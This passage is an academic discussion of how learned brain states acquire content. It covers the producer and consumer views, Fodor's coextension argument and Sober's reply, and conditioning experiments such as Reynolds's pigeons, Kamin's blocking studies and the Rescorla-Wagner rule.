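Balthazar points out that Schulte's argument needs more than a capacity for constancy. If the animal's ancestors always lived under the same conditions, a given object always produced the same stimulation. Both were present whenever the state occurred, so the history does not determine which one the state represents. Balthazar considers this objection minor, since Schulte could restrict his solution to varied histories. Balthazar's main argument, which draws on the psychophysics and chemistry of colour, is that even in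 varied histories some proximal stimulation was always present.

The minor objection matters more for learning than for evolution. Few species have lived for thousands of generations under unchanging light, but a laboratory rat may learn everything it knows about red pellets in one box, under one lamp, at one distance, so its training would contain only one kind of retinal image. A defender of the producer view could still say that evolution gave N1 a distal content, because the rat's ancestors saw red things in all sorts of light, and that the learned connection takes on this content. That may well be true, but then the rewards have contributed nothing to making the content distal.

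### What makes a bite succeed

The consumer view instead determines what the rat's state represents by what must be true for the rat's bite to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a frog, which can't feed on a retinal image or on the light from a fly. Likewise, the rat needs a berry. When only the smell lingers, which remained a problem for Dretske, the rat's state is incorrect because biting there brings no food. Garson and Papineau count it as an advantage of the consumer view that it "skirts this problem entirely".

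The table shows why the consumer view gives a different answer from the probabilistic theories. Suppose the rat bites on each of the 100 occasions when S1 is active. It gets food on the 82 occasions when a berry is there and nothing on the other 18, although the usual image was present on nine of those. Once the rat has bitten, whether it gets food depends on the berry and not on the image, so the berry screens off the image from the reward. But the image screens off the berry from the activation of S1. A theory that considers only what causes the state will therefore tend to treat the retinal image as its content, while one that considers what the resulting behaviour needs will tend to favour the berry.

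Rewards create their own causal chain, however, and the consumer view has to say which link counts as success. The berry reaches the rat's mouth, its taste causes a burst of dopamine, and the burst strengthens S1. Because the burst is the more immediate cause, it may screen off the berry from the strengthening, and "biting will now cause a burst of dopamine" becomes a rival to "there is a berry". Garson and Papineau cannot answer that the dopamine system evolved to signal useful things such as food, because they hold that an addict's learned behaviour has the function of getting the drug, although nothing evolved for that purpose. They need another reason to say that the behaviour's function is to get the drug and not to raise dopamine. One may be that all rewarded behaviour leads to dopamine, so dopamine does not explain why the rat learned to bite red things in particular. This seems promising,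 but it goes beyond the claim that content depends on success.

Garson and Papineau discuss an objection from Rosa Cao (2012), who argues that we should not attribute contents about the outside world to single neurons, because small groups of cells have very little access to anything except the activity of nearby cells. A neuron can register little more than the amount of neurotransmitter at its own synapse. On this view, if the activation of S1 represents anything, it represents something like the fact that N1 is firing.

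Cao is right that the receiving cell, NT, responds in the same way to a given amount of neurotransmitter whatever made N1 fire. This is another case of a near cause screening off a farther one. Garson and Papineau reply that her account does not show that a signal can only be about its nearest normal cause. On the consumer view, the release of neurotransmitter at S1 can mean that something edible is there, because the feeding behaviour it leads to needs something edible.

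Their reply assumes that the consumer of the signal is the whole feeding routine. If the consumer is NT alone, and its only task is to fire when neurotransmitter arrives, then it succeeds whether or not there is a berry. But the history of the two synapses gives a reason to prefer the feeding routine. S2 released neurotransmitter and made NT fire just as S1 did, yet the rat's brain kept only S1. The presence of food can explain that difference, but successful signalling between the cells cannot. Cao's argument is therefore stronger when applied to a neuron whose connections never depended on the results of behaviour.

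### What learning adds to a reflex

On the consumer view, an animal can represent distant things without learning. The frog's response to flies may be entirely innate, but its state still has distal content because the frog needs food, not an image of food. Dretske's 1986 solution requires learning, so it seems to deny definite content to innate perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that by 1988 he had apparently dropped learning as a general requirement, although he still thought it was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

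Learning still provides useful evidence, because it can separate the links of the causal chain within a single life. Suppose a gardener replaces half the rat's bushes with a kind whose red berries are inedible. The rat bites them, gets no food, and gradually comes to rely on smell instead. The connection from the red image to NT weakens and the connection from the smell strengthens, while the bites that bring food are still bites at edible berries. A fixed reflex does not change with experience in this way. A bacterium near a bar magnet keeps following the magnetic field however badly this turns out, and only natural selection over generations could replace the field with a better guide.

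As the rat's connections changed, no particular image or smell accompanied all the rewards, so even a supporter of the producer view has some reason to prefer the berry as the content. The changes also make it harder to say that the content is just a list of signs that happens to change, because the rat added and dropped signs according to whether they led to food.

Not every learner has a history like this. If a rat learned one sign under one lamp and never had to replace it, the pellet and its image occurred together every time the rat was rewarded. The rat might well have learned a new sign if the first had begun to fail, but it never did, so Dretske's argument would have to rely on what the rat was able to learn rather than on what it learned.

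## The coextension problem: properties that were always rewarded together

Even if the rat's state is about the object in front of it and not the image on its retina, the state still has to attribute some property to that object, and every object has many. *Darwin was wrong?* (2009), a blog post on Fodor's views about learning and evolution, describes a rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a bar when it sees a bright red triangle. Everything red that the rat saw in training was also triangular, bright and a closed figure. Suppose that after training, a state R occurs when the triangle appears and makes the rat press. If a red circle also triggers R, then R is correct if it means "red" but wrong if it means "triangle".

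Philosophers call two properties *coextensive* if exactly the same things have them, and *locally coextensive* if this holds only in some region or group. Godfrey-Smith offers "correlated" as the more ordinary word in *It Got Eaten*. Properties can coincide for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a learner could ever encounter one without the other.

### Why properties coincide

Red and triangular coincided because the experimenter used only red triangles. She can show the rat a red circle or a blue triangle in a *decorrelated trial*, where one of two usually paired properties occurs without the other. She can separate "red" from "edible" just as easily with a red plastic bead. A learning history can always separate properties like these, though the rat's actual history may not have.

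Having a heart and having kidneys are the standard example of properties that coincide by natural law. The example is slightly wrong, because insects have a kind of heart and no kidneys, but a vertebrate with a heart normally has kidneys too. A dog could chase vertebrates all its life without meeting one that had a heart but no kidneys. But a surgeon could remove an animal's kidneys and let the dog chase it before it died, which would separate the two properties in that trial. Separating them in a learning history would be impossible only if a law ruled out such interference.

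Other properties coincide by necessity. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist cannot tell from this whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts. The rat's triangle raises the same difficulty. Any closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so no reinforcement history could include one property without the other.

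Finally, we can define a property to fit whatever has happened so far. Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If that time is still to come, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Similarly, we can call a thing "gred" if the rat meets it before next New Year and it is red, or meets it later and it is blue. All the triangles in training were both red and gred. A red triangle in January would be red but not gred, so a longer history could separate these two properties. But we can define another such property for every later date, so no history, however long, can separate red from all of them.

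So decorrelated trials cannot solve the whole problem, and many learners have met very few of them. A list of the situations in which the rat got food is not enough to give its state a definite content. The reason those situations led to learning might determine the content, and Dretske's later theory relies on it.

### Dretske on why a state comes to control behaviour

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This is the *triggering* cause, and it does not explain why someone connected the thermostat to the garage door and not to the furnace. Perhaps an open door cools the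 house or lets the dog out, or perhaps the wiring was a joke. The *structuring* cause is whatever explains the connection.

Dretske applies this to a rat that learns to press a bar when a light is on. Before training, the light already produces some inner state C, but C does not make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food. After enough of these rewards, C makes it press. The light is the triggering cause of each press. The structuring cause is the reason the rat's brain connected C to pressing, which Dretske says is that C indicated that the light was on, when pressing brought food. On his view, C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and having that function is the same as representing the light.

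As Stich (1990) explains the term in *Building Belief*, C *indicates* F if C would not have occurred unless F had obtained. The connection may hold only locally. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, though not in a neighbourhood where animals often press the button. Such connections are so common that C will indicate many things besides F, such as G and H, and Dretske accepts this. In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, he answers that C represents F, and not G or H, because only the fact that C indicates F explains why C causes the movement.

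This improves on counting probabilities, since the word "because" can distinguish properties that always occur together. Suppose that only one key on a ring is brass, and only that key opens the safe. It opens the safe because of its shape, not because it is brass. Similarly, if the rat's brain connected C to pressing because C indicated F, it may be false that it did so because C indicated G.

Stich doubts that Dretske's account gives a single answer. In one possible design for the rat's box, when the experimenter closes switch A, the light goes on and a second switch, B, closes, connecting the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's internal state C then indicates that the light is on, that A and B are closed, that pressing the bar will bring a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing it will bring food. It also indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich thinks it fairly clear that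 C does not have the function of indicating that the grid is working, but he has no idea how to choose among the other candidates.

We can exclude the grid because it also worked when the light was off and pressing brought nothing, so it does not explain why the rat presses only when the light is on. This reasoning does not help with the light and the switches, because they always went on and off together and each contributed to the learning. If the bulb had failed, C would not have occurred, and if B had failed, C would have occurred but pressing would have brought no food. It therefore seems that the brain connected C to pressing both because C indicated the light and because C indicated that B was closed. Dretske needs one of these explanations to be true and the other false.

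The same problem arises outside laboratories. Stich imagines a dog, Fido, whose owner Clyde beats him when drunk. On those evenings Fido can hear Clyde fumbling with the lock, and he learns to hide in the basement at the sound. Fido's internal state indicates the noise, a drunken owner and an approaching beating, and Dretske's account again gives no obvious way to choose which of these it represents.

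Lockery and Stich pursue this problem with one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance, and birds that eat them learn to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but lack the substance. Suppose a bird has eaten several foul monarchs, a viceroy or two, and one harmless monarch. The bird learned only from the foul ones, so Lockery and Stich take Dretske's formula to imply that its state represents "foul monarch", which they find hard to believe. By the same reasoning, if a rat got food on only some of the occasions when a light was on, its state would represent only the rewarded flashes, although nothing in the rat distinguishes those flashes from the rest. But if the bird's state represents everything that triggers it, it represents "monarch or viceroy", and the bird can never be wrong.

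The objection to "foul monarch" is less decisive than they suggest. On the consumer view, avoiding a harmless monarch is a mistake, even though the bird could not have known it was harmless. The rat would make many such mistakes if pressing was rewarded only half the time, but so do the vervets. This content is a bigger problem for Dretske, because the bird's state does not indicate foul monarchs if it also occurs when the bird sees harmless ones. His account would have to give the state the function of indicating something it never reliably indicated.

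Stich adds that it can be unclear whether two properties coincided. He imagines a bird species that lives across a state. At one end there are monarchs but no viceroys, so "monarch" and "monarch or viceroy" cover the same butterflies. At the other end viceroys are common. In between, where viceroys are very rare, a bird avoids one. Whether it has made a mistake depends on how large a region we consider when we ask what the bird's internal state indicates, and Stich sees no principled way to choose the region.

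On Dretske's account, C gets the function of indicating F only once it has come to cause pressing because it indicated F. Ludwig (1993) argues in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that the function therefore arises too late to explain why C causes pressing, and that the real explanation is that C indicated F beforehand. His target is Dretske's claim that the content of a belief explains behaviour. But if Ludwig is right, the objection also limits how Dretske can choose between "red" and "triangle". The choice has to depend on how the box, the rat's senses and the rewards worked before R meant anything.

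### Fodor's argument about "selected for"

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor denies that the corresponding facts about evolution can do this. He begins with the difference between "select" and "select for". If elephants live in Africa, anyone who selects elephants selects things that live in Africa. But someone could select elephants *for* having big ears without selecting them *for* living in Africa, even if all and only the big-eared animals lived there. Philosophers call an expression *intensional* if replacing one term with a coextensive one can make a true sentence false. "Selects for" is intensional, unlike "selects".

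The difference matters for teleosemantics because of the frog. If the small black dots around a frog are nearly always flies, a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Evolution favours both, and it is unclear what would make it true that there was selection for one and not the other. Fodor's argument that nothing could make it true runs as follows:

1. To explain why a population has a trait, the theory of natural selection must claim that there was selection *for* that trait, and not for some other trait that the same creatures had.
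2. What survives and reproduces is a whole creature with all its traits. If two traits always occurred together, the survivors are the same whichever trait selection was for.
3. The difference must therefore lie in *counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, in this case if the two traits had come apart.
4. Only two things could make these counterfactuals true: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win in competition with which others.
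5. Natural selection is not an agent and has no intentions.
6. There are probably no laws of that kind.
7. So natural selection cannot distinguish selection for one of the traits from selection for the other.

If an agent were doing the selecting, its intentions would settle which property was selected for. Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The flowers that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, but Granny is selecting for price. We know this because we know what she would do if zinnias with short roots began to sell better. Talk of "Mother Nature" suggests that evolution also has intentions, and Fodor thinks that much popular writing about evolution depends on that impression.

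Fodor argues against laws of selection on the grounds that the value of a trait varies so much with its surroundings. Being green helps an animal on a green background. Being large helps in some places and hinders in others, and there are a great many large creatures and a great many small ones. Fodor thinks that every science except basic physics has laws with exceptions, so he would accept a law of selection that had them. But he doubts that there is any general tendency here for such a law to describe. He would keep evolutionary explanations as a kind of history. Napoleon may well have lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for his cavalry, but there are no laws about mud and battles, and Fodor thinks that such a story does not support counterfactuals. He concludes that there is very likely no such thing as selection for a trait. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg would rather keep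 Darwin's theory and give up determinate content.

Fodor notes that "what is selected for" works much like "what is reinforced". The rat got food for pressing when it saw red things, and it is equally true that it got food for pressing when it saw triangles. If we say that the rewards reinforced pressing *at red*, we mean something more, apparently that a red circle would have earned food and a blue triangle would not.

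An experimenter's intentions cannot determine what the rat's state means, any more than the trainer's could for the pigeon. She is the kind of agent that Fodor says evolution lacks, and if she meant to reward red, she would have rewarded a red circle. But her intentions determine only which property she meant to reward, and a rat that feeds in a field has no experimenter.

### Conditioning and natural selection as one theory

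In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) argue that Skinner's theory of learning and Darwin's theory of selection are "virtually identical", so anyone who rejects the first has to explain why they accept the second.

They first treat each theory as a box with an input and an output. For natural selection, the input is the mixture of traits in one generation, together with the surroundings, and the output is the mixture in the next. For Skinner's theory, the input is the strengths of an animal's dispositions to respond to stimuli, together with its history of reinforcement, and the output is a new set of strengths. The dispositions compete as organisms do. Both theories also have a source of random variation and a filter. In natural selection, mutation supplies the variation and survival filters it. In Skinner's theory, the animal begins by responding more or less at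 random, and reward filters its responses.

The two theories also have nearly the same restrictions. Both describe processes that act repeatedly on their own results. Both attribute change mainly to the environment, and neither appeals to minds. Both predict that change will be gradual and will keep improving the fit with a constant environment. An animal or a species can therefore stop improving too early, because neither theory allows it to do worse for a while in order to do better later. In both theories, only actual events have effects, which has large consequences for what learners could have learned.

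Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that the last restriction is right for evolution and wrong for learning. They describe someone who considers cheating on their income tax, imagines going to jail, and pays. The thought of jail affected what the person did, although nobody went to jail. Evolution can't be affected by thoughts. The other difference is in the filter. Skinner has laws of association, such as the law of effect, under which a disposition gets stronger the more often it is reinforced. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think these laws are false, but accept that they are an account of how the filter works. They claim that Darwin has no comparable account, and conclude that Skinner's theory is false and Darwin's is empty.

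Either difference might seem to exempt learning from the argument about "selected for". If learners have minds, the learner could be the missing agent. Someone playing a game with coloured shapes might think "the red ones get rewarded", and then there is a fact about whether the rewards taught them about red or about triangles. Much human learning probably works this way. But this doesn't help explain how rewards give a state its content, because the thought was already about red before the rewards confirmed it.

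The law of effect does not determine which property the rat learned about either. A press at a red triangle is a press at something red and at something triangular, so when food follows it, the law strengthens both dispositions equally. The blog post that describes the red triangle presents the resulting dilemma as Fodor's reading of Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on Skinner. If the rat learned about every property that the rewarded stimuli shared, it should press for a dull blue circle, which is also a closed figure, and the theory is false when it does not. If the rat learned about only some of those properties, the theory does not predict which, and its supporters can only wait to see which property the rat responds to and then claim that the rewards reinforced that one.

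This is a fair objection to Skinner, but it shows only that one theory fails to predict what the rat learned. The blog post grants that an experimenter could find out. There could be a fact about what the rewards taught the rat even if no general law of learning entailed it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the comparison between the theories is looser than Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini claim. Evolution built our brains, but they need not learn by the same process. People copy one another, reason, and try things because they seem likely to work. Simple trial and error also plays some part in learning, and there the comparison with selection is close enough for Fodor's argument to apply. Garson and Papineau rely on this same part of learning.

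### Sober's reply: selection for a trait is a matter of causes

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who distinguished "selection of" from "selection for", thinks the argument is wrong about both laws and counterfactuals. For Sober, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait *causes* the organisms to reproduce more successfully. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, applies this to the heart, which makes noise as it pumps. If hearts spread because pumping blood kept animals alive, there was selection for pumping and none for thumping, even though every heart that pumped also thumped.

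Experiments can distinguish the pumping from the noise even in a population where they always occur together. A biologist could muffle the noise and leave the pumping alone, or stop the pumping and keep the noise. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept this method in other cases, agreeing that if whisky on the rocks makes someone tipsy, we can find out whether the whisky or the ice is responsible by serving each without the other. They also grant that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. But they deny that natural selection distinguishes the traits, and they ask for a mechanism that connects the cause of success to selection. Sober answers that no mechanism could link the two, because a trait's causing reproductive success just *is* selection for that trait.

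Godfrey-Smith makes the same point with the example of a single animal that a predator saw and ate because its skin colour stood out. Animals with the conspicuous skin always had an internal organ of an unusual colour too, but the organ had nothing to do with the death. The same can be true of a thousand such deaths, and then there was selection against the skin colour and not against the organ's colour. On this view, we establish the cause by looking at what the traits do, not by first inspecting the counterfactuals, which summarise what we find.

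Sober also defends laws of selection. The pull of gravity on the earth depends on the position of every other body, but nobody infers that there are no laws of gravity. Evolutionary biology has general models that support counterfactuals, such as R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios. In a population that mates at random, where sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. Sober allows that such models may be mathematical truths rather than empirical ones, but he notes that Fodor's argument requires only that laws support counterfactuals. He is less sure that a claim about a single cause needs a law at all. He asks why selection for a trait should need laws of selection if the mud can explain Napoleon's defeat without laws of mud.

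According to Sober, Fodor has since denied that the book rules out selection for one of two coextensive traits, and has said that its thesis is only that there can't be a *theory* of selection for traits. The denial is surprising, because the book says that natural selection "cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits". If the denial is sincere, it removes most of the threat to teleosemantics, which needs there to be a fact about what each state was selected for but doesn't need a general theory of such facts.

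Sober's reply carries over to learning quite well. We can hold that the rewards reinforced pressing at red, and not at triangles, if the redness of the stimuli caused the presses to bring food and their shape did not. This is true even if the experimenter never showed a red circle, because it depends only on what caused the food to arrive.

Sober's definition carries over less well when the question is what the state *represents*. Pumping and thumping are both things an animal does, and only pumping helps it survive. Red and edible are properties of the thing the animal acts on, and each caused part of the rat's success, since the redness led to the bites and the food value made them worthwhile. The definition excludes properties that did nothing, such as the number of letters in the berry's Latin name. But it does not choose between a property that mattered to the response and one that mattered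 to the reward, which is what the producer and consumer views disagree about.

### The sorting machine

Sober had earlier described a toy that sorts balls by size. It contains several disks, each with smaller holes than the one above. The large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, even though the green balls are exactly the small ones.

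In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor discusses a version of the sorting machine in which a filter with round holes lets through round pebbles, all of them red, and stops square ones of another colour. He agrees that a round green pebble would have gone through. He doesn't think this requires a law of sorting, because the mechanism's structure is enough to make the counterfactual true. But he thinks the machine is a poor model of evolution, because competition is central to natural selection and the machine would treat a pebble the same way if it were the only one.

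The later book adds two objections, which Sober quotes. The first is that we understand the toy through its internal workings, whereas the laws of selection are supposed to concern an animal's relations to its surroundings. The second is that it is arbitrary whether the toy selects for being small or for being large, since a person panning for gold wants the big pieces and a person sieving flour wants the small ones. Sober replies that the toy's workings also involve a relation, between the size of the balls and the size of the holes. He accepts that the user decides whether small or large balls count as success, but points out that the toy sorts by size and not by colour either way, and that in evolution survival and reproduction determine what counts as success.

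Fodor's remark about mechanisms helps the case for learned content more than he intended. His argument allowed only agents and laws to make counterfactuals true, but this remark adds mechanisms. A particular learner and its surroundings both have definite mechanisms. Suppose a colour sensor controls the rat's food hopper. Then a red circle would have opened it and a blue triangle would not, even if the rat was never shown either. No law about red things is needed, nor any intention on the experimenter's part. Fodor's point about competition doesn't affect this. Garson and Papineau need competition between synapses to count learning as selection, but the hopper's mechanism determines which property brought food.

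The rat's eyes are also a mechanism, and they may respond to a different property than the hopper does. If R responds to colour and the hopper has a colour sensor, R's content is "red" on both the producer and consumer views. If the hopper has a shape sensor instead, the rat gets the same pellets on the same occasions, but the producer view gives "red" and the consumer view presumably gives "triangle", or perhaps just "pressing will bring food".

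Even properties that coincide by law can play different roles in the mechanism that produces a reward. Suppose a hunter gives his dog the heart of every deer it catches and keeps the kidneys for himself. Every deer the dog caught had both organs, but only the heart fed the dog. If the source of the reward helps to fix content, "animal with a heart" is a better candidate than "animal with kidneys", even if no one ever creates an animal with only one of the organs.

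Contrived properties are harder to judge. An ordinary colour sensor has no connection to a calendar, so the hopper would open for red things in January as it did in December. The rewards therefore depended on red, not on gred. Suppose a second hopper contains a timer that will switch its sensor from red to blue at New Year. Until then, rats trained with the two hoppers could have identical histories and identical brains, though there is some reason to say that the second rat's rewards depended on gred. It seems more natural to say that both rats' states mean "red", and that the second rat will go unrewarded when it responds to red things in January, than to say that a timer that has done nothing yet has already given its state a different meaning. But this view requires a reason to count how the hopper worked on the rewarded occasions and to ignore what it will do later.

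The producer view can sometimes distinguish properties that necessarily occur together. A rat's visual system might detect a triangle by its corners or by its edges, and three separate corners with gaps between them would trigger a corner detector but not an edge detector. If the rat used corners, the producer view could prefer "three-cornered" to "three-sided", although every closed figure with straight sides that has one property also has the other. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts can't be distinguished this way. Any light that reaches a dog's eye from a rabbit comes from the rabbit's parts, and any meat the rabbit provides was part of it, so the causal reply gives no reason to prefer one content to the other.

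## What animals learn when two cues are rewarded together

An experimenter can easily show a pigeon a colour without a shape, though she could not show a dog a rabbit without its parts. Psychologists have often trained animals on two properties together and then tested them with each one alone. They describe the results in terms of *stimulus control*, the extent to which behaviour varies with a given property of the stimulus. If a rat that learned to press at red triangles presses as often at blue triangles and never at red circles, then shape controls its pressing and colour does not.

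### Reynolds's two pigeons

G. S. Reynolds reported the classic experiment in *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), and Vila and Monroy (2015) describe its design in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*. Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck a key. During some three-minute periods the key showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecks brought food at irregular intervals. During others it showed a white circle on a green background, and pecks brought nothing. After six sessions Reynolds stopped the food and presented the parts separately, each shape on a black background and each colour with no shape. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at red. Neither pecked much at the circle or at green.

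Both birds had learned the task, and nothing they did in training showed that they were doing it differently. Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a stimulus that goes with food. By "attend" he meant only that this aspect controls the pecking.

Reynolds tested only two birds, and Vila and Monroy point out that the few direct replications disagree with his result. Farthing and Hearst found in 1970 that colour controlled their pigeons' pecking more than shape did. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, used the same two compounds as Reynolds and also found that colour dominated. They then measured how quickly the birds learned to tell the separate elements apart when pecking brought food again. According to Vila and Monroy, this second test showed that both elements of the rewarded compound could control pecking. A bird that hardly pecks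 at the triangle when there is no food may therefore still have learned something about it, so Reynolds's two birds may have differed less in what they learned than their pecking suggests.

Vila and Monroy ran their own version with four psychology students, who had 30 seconds to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen. The exit was hidden in the right angle of a triangle, next to a purple symbol, so the students could find it by either cue. In separate tests, all four relied more on the symbols. When a second experiment varied the colour of the symbols, geometry had more control than the symbols. So people can also learn more about one cue than another, but these four all favoured the same one, and a change in the materials reversed the preference.

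A recent pigeon experiment comes closer to Reynolds's result. In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) taught six pigeons to sort rings of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle in each ring always matched the category. Of the other four, three matched it and one belonged to the opposite category. A bird could therefore sort every ring correctly by using either the one reliable circle or the majority of the others. They recorded where each bird pecked, and tested it with rings that lacked the reliable circle, rings that had only that circle, and rings in which the reliable circle and the majority indicated opposite categories. After training, attention was focused in some birds and distributed in others.

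### A cue has to make a difference

Reynolds's birds had two cues that predicted food equally well. In other experiments, a cue was present at every reward but did not help predict it. In Jenkins and Harrison's *Effect of Discrimination Training on Auditory Generalization* (1960), pigeons pecked for food while a tone of 1,000 hertz sounded. For some birds the tone never stopped. For others it came and went, and pecks brought food only while it was on. When the experimenters later played other pitches, the first group pecked at much the same rate whatever the pitch, while the second group pecked most at pitches near 1,000 hertz.

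Every rewarded peck in both groups had occurred in the presence of the tone, but the tone gained control only over the birds that got no food when it was absent. Control therefore depended on the contingency between tone and food, not just on their pairing, but contingency cannot be the whole explanation. In *Auditory stimulus control in pigeons*, Rudolph and Van Houten (1977) again rewarded pecks in the presence of a 1,000-hertz tone. One group pecked at a lit key and the other pecked in total darkness. The birds in the dark later distinguished pitches more sharply than the birds with the lit key, apparently because the light on the key had taken control that the tone would otherwise have gained.

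A cue that has come to control an animal's behavior can also lose some of that control. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969), pigeons saw lights of various wavelengths paired with sounds of various frequencies, and only one combination brought food. The experimenter then held either the light or the sound constant at its rewarded value and kept varying the other. The constant cue lost much of its control over pecking, although it was still present at every reward.

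These results support setting aside anything that was always present, such as the working power grid in Stich's example. It is harder to choose between red and triangular, because both were paired with food equally often.

### Blocking

An animal that already knows about one of two cues can treat them differently even when both predict an outcome equally well. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained rats to press a bar for food and then, during some sessions, presented a three-minute noise, a light, or both, followed by a brief shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured learning by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. This ratio is 0.5 if the signal has no effect and 0 if the rat stops pressing during the signal. He tested four groups with the light alone.

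| Training | Median ratio with the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of light and noise together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of light and noise together | 0.45 |
| 24 trials of noise, none with the light | 0.44 |
| 8 trials of light and noise together, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |

The first group learned to fear the light. The second group had the same eight trials with the light, each followed by a shock, but feared it no more than rats that had never had the light paired with a shock. Earlier training with the noise had *blocked* learning about the light. The last group had the same trials as the second in the opposite order and learned a good deal about the light, so the order of trials matters as well as the number of pairings.

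Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* reports that blocking also occurs when the light is trained first and the noise is added later. Increasing the trials with both cues from eight to 24 did not weaken blocking. Cutting the earlier noise trials from 16 to four weakened it considerably, giving a suppression ratio of 0.26.

The rats noticed the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess. Among 153 rats that had learned to fear the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 on the first trial with the light added, before that trial's outcome could have had any effect. The rats could also use the light when it was informative. When Kamin added the light and left out the shock, their ratio on the next such trial was 0.31, compared with 0.02 for rats that heard the noise alone without shock. Kamin therefore suspected that the blocked rats saw the light but did not learn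 about it because the noise already predicted the shock.

Kamin used shock rather than reward, but he reports that H. M. Jenkins obtained very similar results in the same laboratory with pigeons working for food. If so, we cannot reliably tell what an animal learned about a cue from a list of the rewarded occasions on which it was present. Kamin could predict which cue his rats would learn about, whereas Reynolds gives no reason why one bird settled on red and the other on the triangle.

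### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule that explains blocking:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of a cue, meaning how strongly the animal expects the outcome because of that cue, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. The cue's *salience*, α, is how readily the animal learns about it, and β is the learning rate for the outcome. λ is the highest strength the outcome can support, usually 1 if food comes and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The term in brackets, λ − ΣV, is therefore the difference between what happened and what the animal expected, and the animal learns nothing when this difference is zero.

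Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at red triangles. Let β be 1, the salience of red 0.3 and the salience of triangular 0.1, and let both strengths start at 0. On the first trial the bracket is 1, so red rises to 0.3 and triangular to 0.1. On the second trial the bracket is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so red gains 0.18 and triangular gains 0.06. After the third trial, red is at 0.588 and triangular at 0.196. Red always gains three times as much as triangular, and learning stops when the total reaches 1, so the strengths settle at 0.75 and 0.25.

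But 0.75 and 0.25 predict the food no better than 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1. Every split that adds up to 1 predicts it perfectly, because the pigeon has never seen red without triangular. The split it learns depends on the saliences of the two cues and their starting strengths. If earlier training has already brought triangular to 1, the bracket is 0 from the first red triangle onwards and red gains no strength, which is called blocking. A second pigeon with the opposite saliences, 0.1 for red and 0.3 for triangular, will reach 0.25 and 0.75 after the same trials.

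Showing one cue without the other removes this freedom. Suppose that once the first pigeon's strengths have settled, it alternately sees a plain red key without food and a red triangle with food. On the first unrewarded trial the bracket is 0 − 0.75, so red falls by 0.225 to 0.525. The next red triangle restores some of red's strength but also raises triangular. The strengths after each pair of trials change as follows.

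| Pairs of trials | Red | Triangular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Red moves towards 0 and triangular towards 1, the only pair of values that predicts both kinds of trial. The saliences affect only how fast the pigeon reaches these values, but the values themselves depend on the choice of decorrelated trial. If the unrewarded key had shown a red *circle*, the pigeon could have learned about circles too. Many combinations of values would then predict every trial correctly, such as red at 0.5, triangular at 0.5 and circular at −0.5.

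Another result shows why the rule is appealing, but also that it relies on further assumptions. In *Stimulus Selection in Animal Discrimination Learning* (1968), Wagner and colleagues gave animals a light on every trial together with one of two tones, and rewarded half the trials. In one group, one tone always went with the reward and the other never did. In the other group, the reward followed each tone half the time. The light went with the reward equally often in both groups, but it gained much less control over behavior in the group whose tones predicted the reward. Psychologists call this the effect of *relative validity*, because what an animal learns about a cue depends on how well the other cues predict the reward.

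The Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which cues compete, predicts this result only if animals learn faster from rewarded trials than from unrewarded ones. If the three cues are equally salient and the learning rate β is the same on both kinds of trial, the light's associative strength settles at an average of one third in both groups. If β is twice as high on rewarded trials, the light still settles at one third in the group with an informative tone, but at about 0.44 in the other. Rescorla and Wagner allowed β to vary in this way, though it is an extra assumption.

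Chomsky's dilemma, described in the last section, includes the complaint that a theory of reinforcement can't predict which property an animal will respond to. The rule partly answers this complaint. If the saliences of two cues are measured independently, it predicts how control will divide between them before anyone tests them. Without independent measurements, the rule is less useful. Giving red a higher salience for one of Reynolds's birds and triangles a higher salience for the other describes the difference between the birds without explaining it.

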